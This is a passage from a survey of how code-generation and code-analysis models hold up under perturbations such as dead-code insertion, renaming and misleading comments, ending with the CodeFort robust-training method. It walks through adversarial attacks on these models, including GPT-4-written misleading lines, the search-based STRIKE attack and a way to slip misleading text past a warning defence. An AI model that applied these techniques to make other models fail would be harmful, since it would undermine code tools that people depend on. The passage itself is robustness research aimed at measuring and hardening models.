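Comparing two model families mixes the effect of size with that of training data. CodeGen makes it possible to partly separate the two, because each size comes in two versions. The "multi" version was trained on several programming languages, and the "mono" version is the same model after further training on Python, the only language in *ReCode*. The mono model with 2 billion parameters has a robust pass rate of 17.0 per cent and a robust drop of 50 per cent, compared with 11.9 and 59 per cent for the multi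 model with 16 billion. The further training on Python improved robustness more than having eight times as many parameters did.

At 6 billion parameters, robust pass rates range from 5.4 per cent for GPT-J to 17.4 per cent for CodeGen-mono. Wang and colleagues think a more diverse training corpus may explain CodeGen's lead. They also say that CodeGen does worse than InCoder and GPT-J on both relative scores. This is true of Robust Relative, but both CodeGen versions at this size have a slightly smaller robust drop than the other two models when averaged over all the results.

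The form of the input can also matter. Layout edits severely hurt the token-based model that Zheng and colleagues trained, but models given raw bytes during only part of their training were about as robust to these edits as the purely byte-based one. By comparison, CodeGen-mono's robust drop under layout edits rose slightly on both problem sets when the model grew from 2 to 16 billion parameters.

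### Java, C++ and JavaScript

In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) applied the same kinds of perturbation to three other languages. They translated a stricter set of unit tests, averaging over 700 per problem instead of about 7, and corrected 30 to 50 reference solutions in each language. They tested the two InCoder models, the two smaller CodeGen-multi models, and two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Magicoder (2023) and Qwen2.5-Coder (2024).

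Their scores appear to show much less harm from rewrites than those of Wang and colleagues, mainly because they average over the rewrites in a class, whereas *ReCode* requires a model to pass all of them. The scores therefore can't be compared between the two studies, but the effect of model size within the study can be. Three languages and four classes of rewrite give 12 comparisons for each of the two older model families.

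- **Robust pass rate:** the larger InCoder model was ahead in all 12 comparisons. The larger CodeGen model was ahead in seven, level in one and behind in four, and all four were in Java.
- **Robust drop:** the larger InCoder model lost a smaller share in eight comparisons, and the larger CodeGen model in only five.

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that a larger model isn't reliably more robust. Some figures in their discussion don't match their results table, but the table supports the conclusion. Some results in the table are based on very few solved problems. For example, the smallest InCoder model solved 2 per cent of the Java problems, which is three or four of them, so its robust drop of 88 per cent under docstring edits means little.

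The difference between older and newer models is much larger. The next table averages the robust drop over the 12 combinations of language and class, and shows the average drop for dead code separately.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average robust drop (%) | Robust drop under dead code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 1 | 59.3 | 85.7 |
| InCoder | 6 | 50.8 | 85.3 |
| CodeGen-multi | 2 | 47.3 | 88.3 |
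| CodeGen-multi | 6 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
| Magicoder | 7 | 24.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 | 32.1 | 89.0 |

Magicoder lost about half as much as the older models of almost the same size, and Qwen2.5-Coder about two thirds as much. Both had newer training data as well as instruction tuning, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Neither helped against dead code, which remained a weakness in models two years newer than those from 2022. In Java, Magicoder solved 86 per cent of the half-finished functions, but only 4 per cent after dead-code insertion.

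Rabbi and colleagues describe the decoding as greedy but also give a sampling temperature of 0.2, which would let the output vary between runs. If the models did sample, a model could fail one of five versions by chance, and the robust pass rates would be somewhat too low.

They also tried a remedy that needs no training: they asked Magicoder to correct the perturbed docstring's spelling and grammar before generating code. In C++, this turned an average of 6.4 per cent of the cases from failures into successes, but turned 4.3 per cent from successes into failures. The figures for Java were 7.4 and 5.8 per cent, and for JavaScript 11.7 and 4.6. The correction helped more with typos than with reworded descriptions, which is unsurprising, since a description with an ill-chosen synonym may contain no spelling or grammar errors.

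### Repairing faulty programs

A repair model receives a complete buggy function and must write a corrected version. *HEJ-Robust* tests five such models on Java programs with deliberately inserted bugs, using eight kinds of rewrite to produce 1,450 altered programs. The models are two sizes of PLBART and three of CodeT5. Both designs date from 2021, and other researchers had fine-tuned the models for repair.

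Renaming a local variable caused by far the largest loss, 50 to 57 per cent. CodeT5-base, for example, repaired 24.8 per cent of bugs within ten attempts before the renaming and 12.3 per cent after it. Only one name changed in each program, and the new names came from ALERT's procedure for finding natural names. The study suggests that fine-tuned repair models depend on patterns in names. This can't be the whole explanation, because renaming a parameter by the same procedure changed the results by less than 6 per cent, and two of the models improved slightly.

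*HEJ-Robust* also reports that larger models often degrade more than smaller ones, but its figures only partly support this. Seven kinds of rewrite can be compared, after excluding an eighth that applied to only seven bugs. PLBART-large degraded more than PLBART-base on three kinds and less on four, and CodeT5-large had the same split against CodeT5-base. But CodeT5-large degraded less than CodeT5-small on all seven. For example, wrapping code in an error handler cut CodeT5-small's success by 43 per cent and CodeT5-large's by 31. Averaged over the seven kinds, the loss falls slightly with size in both families. All five models have fewer than a billion parameters, so these results can't show what happens in models many times larger.

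### Models of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies reuse parts of *ReCode* for other tasks. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies its robust pass rate to C-to-Rust translation, and *SemRep* (2026) uses its perturbations to test code-editing models. We found no ReCode-style results for code generation by a current frontier model. The sharp drops seen when dead code is inserted therefore come from models that are at least two years old, and newer models may handle it much better.

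The closest evidence comes from *TREAT* (2025), which tests how well models understand a given program rather than how well they write one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost no more than 3 per cent on average under most perturbations, while models that answered without reasoning first lost more. A model that recognises dead code when asked about a program might still make errors because of it when writing one. The result also does not show that size helps, because the developers of both models keep the parameter counts secret and both models reason before they answer.

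## Instruction-tuned models under rewrites and searched attacks

Rabbi and colleagues' results don't include a comparison between a model and its own instruction-tuned version, so they can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested one pair that comes close, StarCoder and WizardCoder, both from 2023.

### StarCoder and WizardCoder

StarCoder is a code generator trained on permissively licensed public code. The developers of WizardCoder trained StarCoder further on programming tasks and answers generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues don't give the models' sizes or say which release of WizardCoder they used. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (Hossen and Hei, 2025) lists two releases. The earlier one has 15 billion parameters, about as many as StarCoder, and the later one has 33 billion and is based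 on DeepSeek-Coder instead. Zhang and colleagues cite the June 2023 paper that introduced WizardCoder, so they probably tested the earlier release.

The test used *ReCode*'s perturbations, with five draws per problem. Each cell below shows these percentages: the nominal pass rate, the robust pass rate and, in brackets, the robust drop.

| Class of perturbation | StarCoder | WizardCoder | CodeGen-16B |
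|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 41.3 → 11.6 (71.9) | 53.3 → 20.4 (61.7) | 39.2 → 15.8 (59.7) |
| Function name | 41.3 → 15.3 (62.9) | 53.3 → 29.1 (45.5) | 39.2 → 27.0 (31.3) |
| Code | 59.3 → 4.2 (92.9) | 61.1 → 9.9 (83.9) | 56.8 → 5.5 (90.2) |
| Layout | 59.3 → 23.6 (60.2) | 61.1 → 28.1 (54.0) | 56.8 → 39.6 (30.3) |

WizardCoder has a smaller drop than StarCoder in all four classes. On the plain prompts, which the docstring and function-name tests use, it solves 12 percentage points more of the unchanged problems, so its higher robust pass rate there is partly due to greater skill. On the prompts that include half the solution, the two models solve similar shares of the unchanged problems (59.3 and 61.1 per cent). WizardCoder's robust pass rate under code rewrites is below 10 per cent, but still more than double StarCoder's, a difference too large to be chance on 1,138 problems.

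CodeGen-16B dates from 2022 and has no instruction tuning, yet its drop is smaller than WizardCoder's for function names and layout. For docstrings, Zhang and colleagues report a drop of 69.7 per cent, but their pass rates imply 59.7, so one of the figures must be a misprint. If the pass rates are right, CodeGen's drop is slightly smaller there too. Under layout edits, StarCoder's drop is 6 points larger than WizardCoder's and 30 points larger than CodeGen's. A model's initial training evidently matters a great deal here, and instruction tuning closed only a small part of the gap.

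### Misleading lines written by GPT-4

Hossen and Hei tested only instruction-tuned models. Their attack, DegradePrompter, adds one to three lines to the end of a programming problem. They define the ideal attack as a search for added lines that make a model fail a problem it otherwise solves, while keeping the prompt close in meaning to the original. In place of this search, they ask GPT-4 once per problem to write something misleading, and give every model the same lines without first checking whether they work. The results therefore show how plausible distractions affect the models. A search against each model would probably cause more failures.

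For comparison, they also drew lines at random from a short hand-written list. One entry is:

```python
    # Two pointers approach!
    left, right = 0, len(nums) - 1
```

Whether such lines preserve a program's meaning depends on the problem. In `count_below`, they add two unused variables and a bad hint, but the function still works. The first problem in HumanEval calls its list `numbers`, so the second line would crash there. Other entries, such as `flag = 0`, are harmless almost anywhere. GPT-4 was instructed to write unused variables, needless control statements, comments that suggest a wrong approach and examples of poor user input. The instructions require valid Python syntax but not unchanged behaviour, so only some of the added lines are meaning-preserving rewrites, and the rest are distracting text. The results aren't broken down by type.

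Hossen and Hei limit the distance between the two prompts' embeddings. The distance averaged about 0.04, where identical prompts score 0. This limit is a weak safeguard because a short false hint barely changes the embedding of a long problem description.

An instruction-tuned model replies with a complete program, so it can leave out the added lines, whereas in *ReCode* the model has to continue directly after the altered code. A model can fail Hossen and Hei's test by following a false comment, which is a different fault from misreading dead code. Instruction tuning could make models more prone to following false comments, since it trains them to follow suggestions in the prompt.

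The next table shows the share of its pass rate that each model lost when GPT-4's lines were added. These losses are averages over ten attempts per problem with one set of added lines, so they aren't comparable with robust drops. The last two columns show how much of the loss a warning in the prompt recovered.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | HumanEval, unchanged (%) | Loss, HumanEval (%) | Loss, MBPP (%) | Recovered, HumanEval (%) | Recovered, MBPP (%) |
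|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 7 | 40.1 | 25.4 | 25.2 | 52.0 | −3.9 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 13 | 45.2 | 18.4 | 25.4 | 55.4 | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 34 | 49.1 | 13.0 | 25.3 | 34.4 | −3.8 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 34 | 73.4 | 17.3 | 17.9 | 102.4 | 50.4 |
| OctoCoder | 15 | 38.0 | 32.1 | 22.4 | 21.3 | 16.3 |
| WizardCoder | 15 | 55.3 | 34.4 | 24.7 | 16.8 | 18.4 |
| WizardCoder | 33 | 76.6 | 17.5 | 13.6 | 51.5 | 47.2 |
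| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 6.7 | 72.6 | 15.7 | 14.1 | 61.4 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 33 | 75.7 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 79.2 | 38.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | secret | 82.3 | 23.9 | 21.6 | 47.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | secret | 74.8 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 94.6 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o | secret | 92.7 | 2.7 | 13.9 | 64.0 | 54.5 |

Hossen and Hei conclude that commercial models are more resilient than open ones. On HumanEval, this is true of GPT-4o, but Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost about a quarter of their pass rate, more than either DeepSeek model. Hossen and Hei also write that the larger CodeLlama models aren't much more resilient than the smallest. This holds on MBPP, where all three lost 25 per cent, but on HumanEval the loss gets steadily smaller as model size increases.

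The hand-written lines produce larger differences between the models. On HumanEval, they lowered OctoCoder's pass rate by 53 per cent and WizardCoder-15B's by 32 per cent, but GPT-4o, the smaller DeepSeek model and Phind-CodeLlama each lost less than 5 per cent. Claude 3 Sonnet did marginally better with these lines, which had nothing to do with the problem, but GPT-4's tailored lines lowered its pass rate by nearly a quarter.

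### Warning the model

The defence that Hossen and Hei tried requires no training. The prompt tells the model that the problem may contain misleading code or statements and that it should solve only the task in the docstring. If C is the pass rate on unchanged problems, A the rate under attack and D the rate under attack with the warning, the recovered share is

recovered = (D − A) / (C − A)

Claude 3 Sonnet scored 78.7 per cent on unchanged MBPP problems, 61.7 under attack and 74.2 with the warning, so it recovered 12.5 of the 17.0 points it had lost, or 73.5 per cent. The three commercial models recovered more than half of their MBPP losses, whereas the CodeLlama-Instruct models recovered almost nothing. Models that were better at programming generally benefited more from the warning.

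The ratio is unreliable when the loss is small; GPT-4o's 64 per cent on HumanEval, for example, corresponds to 1.6 points. There is also no result for the warning on unchanged problems, so some of the gain may come from a more detailed prompt. Phind-CodeLlama's 102.4 per cent is consistent with this, since it means that the model did slightly better under attack with the warning than on the original problems without it. GPT-4 wrote the added lines without being shown the warning. An attacker who knew of the warning could put the misleading text in the docstring, which the warning tells the model to trust.

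### Changes to characters, words and statements

In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) sorted perturbations by whether they alter characters, words or whole statements. They used the perturbations from *ReCode* and six from OpenAttack, a toolkit of attacks on language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2024, was the only one of their six models with instruction tuning. The others were CodeLlama-7B, two CodeGen models with 2 billion parameters, InCoder-1B and GPT-J.

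They conclude that models withstand statement-level changes to code best and word-level changes worst. For Llama-3, the choice of prompts largely explains this ranking. Its median pass rate on HumanEval was 65.2 per cent under statement-level changes and 61.6 per cent under both character- and word-level changes. But five of the six statement-level changes apply to prompts that include half the solution, on which the model's pass rate is about 66 per cent before any change. Only half of the character- and word-level changes apply to such prompts. The rest apply to plain prompts, on which the pass rate is about 58 per cent before any change. The median drop is 0.9 per cent for character- and statement-level changes and 1.8 per cent for word-level changes. On MBPP, word-level changes do the least harm.

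The results for single rewrites are more informative. For each one, the table shows the drop in Llama-3's pass rate and the share of all problems whose result changed in either direction.

| Rewrite | Drop, HumanEval (%) | Changed, HumanEval (%) | Drop, MBPP (%) | Changed, MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming to a plausible name | 0.9 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| Renaming to `VAR_0` | 3.7 | 11.0 | 0.8 | 14.5 |
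| Renaming to a random string | 2.7 | 7.9 | 0.2 | 14.1 |
| Switch between for and while | 2.7 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 12.1 |
| Operand swap | −0.9 | 7.9 | −2.7 | 11.1 |
| Dead-code insertion | 22.0 | 23.2 | 28.9 | 30.8 |

Renaming changes Llama-3's result on about one MBPP problem in seven, but its pass rate drops only slightly because the gains and losses nearly cancel out. This test used only one perturbed version of each problem, so the drop would be larger with five.

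Dead code is again the most harmful rewrite, though it harms Llama-3 less than the older models. On HumanEval, Llama-3 lost 22 per cent, while the other five models lost between 36 and 55 per cent. The CodeGen-mono model lost 36 per cent with one version of the rewrite, compared with about 71 per cent in *ReCode*'s test with five, so Llama-3's loss would probably also rise considerably with five. On MBPP, the comparison with older models is unreliable. Liu and colleagues' pass rates for the CodeGen-mono model are identical, for all six rewrites, to those Wang and colleagues obtained with five versions. They therefore appear to be worst-of-five results, which would exaggerate the gap between this model's 90 per cent loss under dead code and Llama-3's 29 per cent.

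Changes to the task description hurt Llama-3 more than most code rewrites did. On HumanEval, random capitals and synonym substitution each cut its pass rate by 17 per cent, and translating the description into another language and back cut it by 15 per cent. The OpenAttack methods lowered its pass rate by at most about 3 per cent on HumanEval but by 40 to 46 per cent on MBPP. Six methods that work in different ways all left the MBPP pass rate between 33 and 36 per cent, which suggests a common cause in the test, perhaps how the altered descriptions were put back into the prompts. Liu and colleagues checked 381 altered samples by hand and found that some OpenAttack edits had damaged the meaning.

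Liu and colleagues were surprised to find Llama-3 more robust than CodeLlama, a model specialised in code. CodeLlama's result looks like a fault in the set-up. The model solved only about 5 per cent of the plain HumanEval problems, whereas the instruction-tuned version of the same size solved 40 per cent in Hossen and Hei's test. Changing the tabs and spaces used for indentation raised CodeLlama's pass rate on half-finished functions from 19 to 56 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a sensitivity to whitespace, but a gain that large probably means the original prompts were badly formatted.

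### A searched attack from 2026

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents STRIKE, an attack that, unlike these tests, searches for the rewrite that does the most damage to a particular model. It needs only the target model's outputs, including its confidence on classification tasks. A separate language model first proposes new versions of each block of code by inserting one to four lines that have no effect, rewriting loops and conditions, or reordering independent statements. STRIKE tries combinations of these and keeps the one that most lowers the target's confidence in the right answer. It then renames variables and functions in the same way, one at a time, until the target gives a wrong answer or several renamings in a row bring no improvement.

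The main targets were CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, small models from 2020 and 2021. STRIKE succeeded on 98.5 per cent of the programs that they had classified correctly in a vulnerability detection task, and on 35.5 per cent in duplicate detection. The difference probably has much to do with the models' accuracy, which was 96 to 97 per cent on duplicates but only 64 to 65 per cent on vulnerabilities. Because the vulnerability task has two possible answers, the models were barely better than guessing at it, which makes their answers easy to change.

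The same caution applies to the newest target, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B from 2024. STRIKE made the model misclassify 99.96 per cent of the programs it had classified correctly, using about 800 queries per program, but the model's accuracy on unchanged programs was only 62 per cent. Duan and colleagues didn't attack any model that writes code from a description, or any large instruction-tuned model.

Their evidence that the rewrites preserve behaviour is stronger than in most such studies. They could compile and run about 88 per cent of the vulnerability examples before and after the attack, and the observed behaviour stayed the same in more than 98 per cent of those. Broken programs therefore do not explain the near-total success rate.

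Against CodeBERT, STRIKE depends more on renaming than on changes to the code's structure. Averaged over three tasks, the full attack succeeded on 77 per cent of programs, compared with 63 per cent without structural changes and 29 per cent without renaming. When generators face random rewrites, by contrast, dead code does far more damage than new names. The tasks and models differ, but the search may also explain part of this contrast, since searched names did far more damage than random ones to the model that Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested. Llama-3's steady pass rate under random renaming therefore doesn't show that it would withstand names chosen to make it fail.

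Running this kind of search on a code generator takes a lot of compute but is feasible. If it took 800 queries per problem, attacking all 164 HumanEval problems would require generating and testing about 131,000 programs. By comparison, Hossen and Hei generated 1,640 programs for each model and type of prompt.

Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small models on STRIKE's examples and tested them on attack examples made from other programs. The vulnerability detectors then classified 69 per cent of STRIKE's examples correctly and kept their accuracy on unchanged code. Code summarization models gained less. On BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference text, CodeT5 scored about 12 on STRIKE's examples and about 20 on unchanged programs. As with ALERT's hardening, the test used a fixed set of attack examples rather than a new search against the retrained model.

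Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 149 papers on the security of code models and compared six recent ones themselves. They report that vulnerability detection remains brittle under semantics-preserving changes, and list this weakness for both large language models and fine-tuned encoders. In some of their experiments, higher accuracy came with weaker robustness.

### Separating the tuning from the base model

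Some of Hossen and Hei's models share a base model, which allows a rough check of how much the base matters. WizardCoder-33B and DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-33B both come from DeepSeek-Coder but had different instruction tuning. They lost fairly similar amounts to GPT-4's lines, 17.5 and 12.7 per cent on HumanEval and 13.6 and 13.4 per cent on MBPP. WizardCoder-15B had similar tuning data to WizardCoder-33B but a different base, and it lost 34.4 per cent on HumanEval and 24.7 per cent on MBPP. Size can't explain this, since the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost only about 15 per cent on both sets. The base model seems to account for most of the difference.

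Phind-CodeLlama and CodeLlama-Instruct-34B are both tuned from CodeLlama, but Phind-CodeLlama solves 73 per cent of HumanEval and CodeLlama-Instruct-34B solves 49 per cent. The tuning that made Phind-CodeLlama much better at programming didn't consistently make it more robust. It lost a larger share of its score than CodeLlama-Instruct-34B on HumanEval (17.3 per cent against 13.0) and a smaller share on MBPP (17.9 against 25.3).

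The comparison between StarCoder and WizardCoder remains the only direct evidence that instruction tuning helps, but the tuning changed more than the format of the training data. WizardCoder was also trained for longer, and on answers generated by stronger models. Zhang and colleagues found that further training on ordinary code made CodeGen more robust to docstring, function-name and layout changes, so WizardCoder's gains on those changes may not come from instructions. The same training barely helped CodeGen against code rewrites. WizardCoder's improvement on code rewrites, from 4.2 to 9.9 per cent, is therefore the best candidate for a real effect of either instruction tuning or the better answers used in it. Separating the two would require training two copies of one base model on the same solutions, one with the solutions as plain code and the other with them as replies to instructions.

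## CodeFort: robust training of code generators

Zhang and colleagues designed CodeFort, a framework from Amazon's AWS AI Labs that appeared in November 2024, to make robust training practical for models with billions of parameters. They thought searching for the most damaging rewrite would take too much computation, so they trained on random rewrites and added techniques from work on image classifiers and encoders. The generators they trained date from 2022.

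### Pairing each program with a perturbed copy

CodeFort randomly picks up to two of *ReCode*'s perturbations to apply to a program x. It draws one concrete change from each, such as a particular variable and its new name, and applies the changes in sequence to produce a perturbed copy x̃.

Some of the techniques compare the model's predictions on the two versions, which requires knowing which tokens correspond. CodeFort therefore labels every token in both versions:

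- **U** for a token that no perturbation has touched
- **F** for a token that belongs to a context-free perturbation, such as a typo or dead code
- **S** for a token that belongs to a context-sensitive perturbation, such as a renamed variable

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a short sequence in which each letter stands for a token.

| Position | Token in the original | Its label | Token in the copy | Its label |
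|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | U | a | U |
| 1 | c | S | b | F |
| 2 | d | U | x | S |
| 3 | e | U | d | U |
| 4 | f | U | e | U |
| 5 | g | F | f | U |
| 6 | h | F | y | F |
| 7 | c | S | x | S |
| 8 | i | S | z | S |
| 9 | | | z | S |

Two context-free changes insert `b` and replace `g h` with `y`. Two context-sensitive changes rename `c` to `x` in both places and `i` to the two-token name `z z`. The original has nine tokens and the copy has ten, so the same position may hold different tokens. The untouched (U) tokens `a`, `d`, `e` and `f` are at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4 in the original and at 0, 3, 4 and 5 in the copy. Both versions always have the same U tokens in the same order, so CodeFort can match them one by one.

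### Learning to read dead code without learning to write it

Random augmentation replaces some of the programs in each training batch with their perturbed copies:

L_DA = Σⱼ [ aⱼ · L(x̃ⱼ) + (1 − aⱼ) · L(xⱼ) ]

Here L is the usual next-token loss, and aⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues set p to 25 per cent. A renaming applies throughout the program, so the model learns to keep using the new name.

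The drawback is that L covers every token, including typos and dead code, so the model also learns to produce them. CodeFort's remedy is to leave the F tokens out of the loss:

L_masked(x̃) = −Σ log p(x̃ᵢ | x̃₁, …, x̃ᵢ₋₁), summed over every i whose label isn't F

In the ten-token example, this loss skips `b` and `y` and covers the other eight tokens. The skipped tokens stay in the model's input. If `count_below` contains the inserted lines `if False:` and `total += 1`, the model isn't trained to write them, but it is trained to write `if nums[i] < limit:` straight after them. This trains it to continue past dead code, which CodeGen failed to do in *ReCode*'s tests.

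Batch augmentation keeps all the originals and adds the perturbed copies to them:

L_MBA = Σⱼ [ aⱼ · L_masked(x̃ⱼ) + L(xⱼ) ]

With 256 programs in a batch, random augmentation gives the model 192 originals and 64 perturbed copies on average. Batch augmentation gives it all 256 originals and 64 perturbed copies, which lowers the perturbed share from 25 to 20 per cent.

### Logit pairing and name dropout

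The next technique comes from image classification. A classifier computes a score called a logit for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Adversarial training teaches it to give an image and its attacked version the same label. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty for any difference between the two sets of logits:

J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ D( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) )

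J is the adversarial training loss on m images, f gives the logits, D is a squared difference and λ is the weight of the penalty. They reasoned that labels only identify two images as members of the same class, and that the penalty adds the information that they are versions of the same image.

For a generator, every next-token prediction is a classification with the whole vocabulary as its classes. CodeFort compares the predictions at matched U tokens, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If uᵢ and ũᵢ are the positions of the i-th U token in the original and in the copy, the loss for one program is

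L_ALP = Σᵢ KL( p(· | x before ũᵢ in the copy) ‖ p(· | x before uᵢ in the original) )

In the example, the loss compares the model's prediction of `d` after `a c` with its prediction of `d` after `a b x`, and does the same for `e` and `f`. The pair for `a` adds nothing to the loss because no text comes before it.

Suppose that, after the opening line of the loop in `count_below`, the model gives `if` a probability of 0.8 and a blank line 0.2. When dead code comes between that line and the prediction, the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58, and it falls to zero when the two predictions agree. CodeFort moves the prediction on the perturbed text towards the one on the original. Zhang and colleagues also tried moving the two predictions towards each other, and pairing only the tokens that the model predicted correctly, but both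 variants did slightly worse. They kept the name "adversarial logit pairing", although the perturbed copies are chosen at random rather than by an adversary.

A variant called name dropout stops the model from attending to a tenth of the variable and function names and penalises the resulting change in its predictions. If Dp(x) is the program with those names hidden, the loss at each U token is

KL( p(· | Dp(x)) ‖ p(· | x) ) + KL( p(· | Dp(x̃)) ‖ p(· | x̃) )

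where each prediction uses only the text before that token. The aim is to make the model rely less on particular names.

### Contrastive learning, from encoders to generators

Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar representations to versions of the same program and different ones to other programs. In *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020), Jain, Jain and colleagues did this with 1.8 million JavaScript functions, which they rewrote with compiler tools. The loss for a representation h and its partner h⁺ is

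−log( exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(h, h′)/τ) )

where s measures similarity, the sum runs over the partner and all the unrelated programs, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss is small when the partner is much closer than anything else.

ContraCode was tested on 274 human-written solutions to 33 programming problems. The encoder had to tell whether two programs solved the same problem. In the attacked versions of the test, one program in each pair was replaced with the most harmful of several sampled rewrites. The scores below are the percentage chance that the encoder rates a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching one, so guessing would score 50.

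| Training before the test | Unchanged programs | Worst of 4 rewrites | Worst of 16 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting hidden tokens | 74.0 | 25.8 | 4.5 |
| Contrastive | 75.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 79.4 | 37.8 | 10.1 |

Contrastive learning greatly improved robustness, but adding token prediction removed most of the benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that token prediction makes a model rely on features that rewrites easily disturb. A code generator needs token prediction because it writes code by predicting tokens.

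Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) also combined contrastive training with token prediction in *ContraBERT*, starting from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. They used nine kinds of perturbation, five for code and four for comments. To test robustness, they took programs that a model had correctly matched with others for the same problem and renamed up to eight variables at random. CodeBERT still matched about 40 per cent correctly, and its ContraBERT version matched 65 per cent. On translation from Java to C#, contrastive training alone cut exact matches from 59.0 to 34.6 per cent, while the combination left them at 59.0.

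These encoders are small and date from 2020 to 2023, but a later comparison supports the result. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) tested seven models, including the generators Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, on identifying a program's author. Attacks that renamed identifiers or reordered statements succeeded much less often against the two ContraBERT models than against the rest.

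Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to generators in three ways, at different levels of detail:

- **ContraSeq** compares whole programs. An encoder usually has a special token whose representation summarises the input. A generator has none, so CodeFort averages the model's final-layer representations over all tokens. A program and its perturbed copy are partners, and everything else in the batch counts as unrelated.
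- **ContraToken** compares beginnings of the same program. The text up to `d` in the original and the text up to `d` in the copy are partners, while beginnings that end at other tokens count as unrelated.
- **ContraName** compares names within one version. In the example, the two occurrences of `c` should have similar representations, and that of `i` should be different. For the two-token name `z z`, CodeFort averages the representations of both tokens.

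If G₁, G₂ and so on are the groups of representations for each name, and G contains all of them, the ContraName loss is

−log( Σₖ Σ exp(s(h, h′)/τ) over h, h′ in Gₖ / Σ exp(s(h, h′)/τ) over h, h′ in G )

### Training CodeGen on The Stack

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of CodeGen's Python version on The Stack, a collection of permissively licensed public code that the models had not been trained on. The model with 350 million parameters trained on half of the collection, about 136 million examples. The 2-billion-parameter model trained on 2.56 million examples and the 6-billion-parameter model on 1.28 million.

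The full method combines masked batch augmentation, logit pairing and name dropout, with equal weights and no contrastive losses. For the quarter of examples that are perturbed, it needs twice as much memory as random augmentation because the model processes each original together with its perturbed copy. This overhead is modest compared with that of adversarial training.

The test covered all 1,138 problems in HumanEval and MBPP, with ten draws of each type of perturbation. The table averages the results over the four classes of perturbation: docstring, function name, code and layout.

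| Parameters | Training | Nominal pass rate (%) | Robust pass rate (%) | Robust drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | None (original model) | 21.9 | 4.3 | 80.3 |
| 350 million | Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.7 | 7.5 | 68.2 |
| 350 million | Random augmentation | 24.1 | 10.6 | 55.9 |
| 350 million | Full method | 24.7 | 12.5 | 49.3 |
| 2 billion | None (original model) | 38.1 | 11.7 | 69.2 |
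| 2 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.6 | 16.7 | 57.9 |
| 2 billion | Random augmentation | 38.8 | 22.9 | 41.0 |
| 2 billion | Full method | 38.3 | 23.2 | 39.6 |
| 6 billion | None (original model) | 44.3 | 13.7 | 69.1 |
| 6 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.3 | 20.2 | 57.3 |
| 6 billion | Random augmentation | 45.3 | 28.1 | 38.1 |
| 6 billion | Full method | 45.5 | 29.6 | 35.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning is the fair baseline, because training on more code by itself raised the largest model's robust pass rate by 6.5 points. CodeFort's full method added another 9.4 points, 7.9 of them from random augmentation alone. In the 2-billion-parameter model, random augmentation provided 6.2 of the 6.5 points gained. The more elaborate techniques contributed most in the smallest model, where they provided 1.9 of the 5.0 points gained.

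Significance tests show a similar pattern. The full method was significantly better than random augmentation on docstring edits at all three model sizes and on layout edits at two. On code rewrites, it was significantly better only in the smallest model, and random augmentation was significantly better in the 2-billion-parameter model.

Robust training also lowered the largest model's pass rate on plain prompts, from 47.3 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to 45.5 per cent with the full method. Random augmentation caused a similar loss, so masking the unnatural tokens did little to prevent it. Jain and colleagues had earlier found that augmentation lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points in three small models that they trained from scratch on labelled code. *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which augmentation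 by refactoring brought only limited and inconsistent gains. CodeGen with 350 million parameters is an exception, as its pass rate on plain prompts rose slightly, perhaps because it was trained for much longer.

### Most of the gain comes from dead code

The CodeFort abstract highlights that the average robust drop under code rewrites across the three models fell from 95.0 to 55.0 per cent. For the largest model, the drop fell from 95.3 to 47.9 per cent. Random augmentation reduced the three-model average to 56.5 per cent, so it accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

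The results for single rewrites show what the models learned. The next table gives the pass rates of the 6-billion-parameter model, which are robust pass rates in every row except the first.

| Rewrite | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Random augmentation (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Dead-code insertion | 3.3 | 38.9 | 41.2 |
| Dead-code insertion, last position | 14.4 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
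| Switch between for and while | 50.4 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
| Operand swap | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| Renaming to a plausible name | 49.1 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
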